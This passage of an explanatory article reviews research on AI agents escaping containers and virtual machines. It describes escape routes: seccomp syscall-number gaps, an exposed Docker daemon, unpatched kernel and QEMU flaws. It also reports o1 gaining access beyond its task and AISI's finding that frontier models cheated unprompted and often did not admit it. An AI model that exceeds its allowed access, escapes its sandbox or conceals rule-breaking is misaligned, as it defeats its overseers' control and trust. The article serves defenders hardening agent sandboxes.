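In other ways, the tests may understate the risk. The agents were simple programs with little more than a command line, and the researchers expect that better-equipped ones could do more. AISI has kept some scenarios private to help show whether later models have learned to escape or are just reproducing published solutions.

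The researchers advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a hypervisor is the bare minimum. This is reasonable advice for an agent that runs unknown code. But the level 1 results matter more to a user deciding how to provide a daemon, because updates won't fix a mounted Docker socket.

There isn't much other research to compare with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, counts six papers on escapes and similar attacks, and some of those measure something else, such as RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write dangerous code. In more than 4,000 cases with 19 models, agents were more likely to refuse risky operations on the computer than code with subtle faults. A malicious package usually looks like ordinary code, so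 an agent's caution may not help much against one.

### Tests of stronger sandboxes

Edera, which sells a container platform that gives each workload its own kernel, ran the benchmark's scenarios against its own product. It reports in *Container Escape Benchmark* that it ran all of them on a live Kubernetes cluster and that none led to an escape from a properly configured deployment. This is plausible because a flaw in a container's kernel doesn't reach the host if the two have different kernels. But none of the scenarios includes a flaw in a hypervisor, so the test didn't cover the part that Edera's customers rely on. The headline's claim that models "Escaped Docker 18 times" is wrong, because there were 18 scenarios and the models solved only half of them in the first results.

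The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a test of nine models in a sandbox that combined Landlock, Docker's network isolation and a seccomp filter. Several models found the same gap without help. The kernel accepts some system calls under more than one number, and the filter checked only one set of numbers. A filter that blocks every call not explicitly allowed closes this gap. This account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark, but it is a useful warning about home-made filters that list only forbidden calls.

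The most worrying test so far involved a virtual machine. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and told it to escape from a virtual machine on a developer's Linux computer. The machine used QEMU, a common virtual machine monitor, with KVM. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the model got out three times:

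1. It first used recently published flaws in the host's kernel.
2. The tester installed all available updates. The model then used flaws that were already public but that the Linux distribution hadn't fixed yet, or that nobody had classified as security problems.
3. The tester rebuilt QEMU and the software it depends on from the latest source code. The model found several flaws that nobody had reported before.

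The model worked for hours without help, dropped approaches that failed, and downloaded code and research papers. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes and agrees with the tester's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine isn't enough to contain a model with these skills.

The test covered one model on one computer, and the model had been told to escape. The virtual machine was general-purpose, and the tester notes that even a virtual display gave the model more to attack. A microVM has no display and far fewer devices, so it would probably lack some of these flaws. But Firecracker microVMs also depend on KVM and the host's kernel, so they might not have stopped the first escape. An egress policy that allowed only a package mirror would at least have kept the model from looking up research while it worked.

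The second escape is the hardest to prevent because an operator can't install an update that doesn't exist yet. Running the virtual machine on a computer that holds nothing valuable limits the damage from all three escapes. SandboxEscapeBench relies on a virtual machine to hold models that have escaped from a container, so anyone who runs the benchmark with a model like GPT 5.6-Cyber now needs a stronger outer layer than a standard virtual machine on an office network.

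### How o1 used an exposed Docker daemon

All these models had instructions to escape. OpenAI's o1 did not. OpenAI (2024) says that its training taught it to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, and during a security test in 2024 an early version applied this to the test system itself. OpenAI described the episode in the safety report for o1-preview, the first public version:

1. The model's task was to break into a program in another container and find a flag. Because of a bug in the test system, that container never started.
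2. The model couldn't connect to it and searched the network for the cause. It found that the Docker daemon on the test's host was accepting requests from the network, which was a configuration mistake.
3. It used the daemon to list the containers on the host, found the broken one and tried to work out what was wrong with it.
4. When that failed, it had the daemon start a new copy of the container with different start-up settings, and this copy gave it the flag.

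The model didn't exploit any flaw in Docker. Requiring a client certificate, or keeping the daemon off the network, would have prevented this.

OpenAI said the incident didn't lead to a wider compromise and that additional network restrictions, threat monitoring and other precautions kept its infrastructure secure. The host was itself a virtual machine. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power-seeking in it, because when the model's original goal turned out to be impossible, it gained more access than it had been given.

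Both descriptions seem fair. A human engineer might have restarted the container too, although a careful one would have asked first. The case is useful for people who run coding agents because it didn't require a hostile model or an attacker. A container failed to start, as often happens in development, and the agent had a goal and could reach the daemon.

In SandboxEscapeBench, some newer models that had crashed their sandbox and couldn't continue tried to tell the people running the test. They had no other option by then, and they rarely did this before the crash. Instructing agents to stop and report a broken environment may help, but it is no substitute for closing the daemon's port.

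### How often models break the rules unasked

The o1 incident wasn't an isolated lapse. In a later study of its cyber tests, AISI looked for cheating, which it defines as taking an action that is outside the task or against its rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model that it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates and says that nobody had prompted the models to do it:

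| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Much of this behavior has nothing to do with containers. Some models looked up solutions online or guessed the answer, while others attacked the test's infrastructure. The rates may be lower in everyday programming, because they come from hacking exercises, where unusual methods may reasonably seem welcome.

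AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks training methods matter a good deal. Mythos Preview was the best at escaping when told to, but it cheated least. A high score on an escape test is therefore not a sign that a model will try to escape on its own. However, a model that rarely breaks the rules can still do serious damage when it does.

Reports of agents misusing a Docker daemon need careful reading for the same reason. The Coalition for Secure AI lists Codex among the agents that have used a Docker socket to get out of their workspace, but the case it refers to was a demonstration.

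According to AISI, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. An operator who wants to know what an agent did with its daemon should therefore keep a log of the requests where the agent can't change it.
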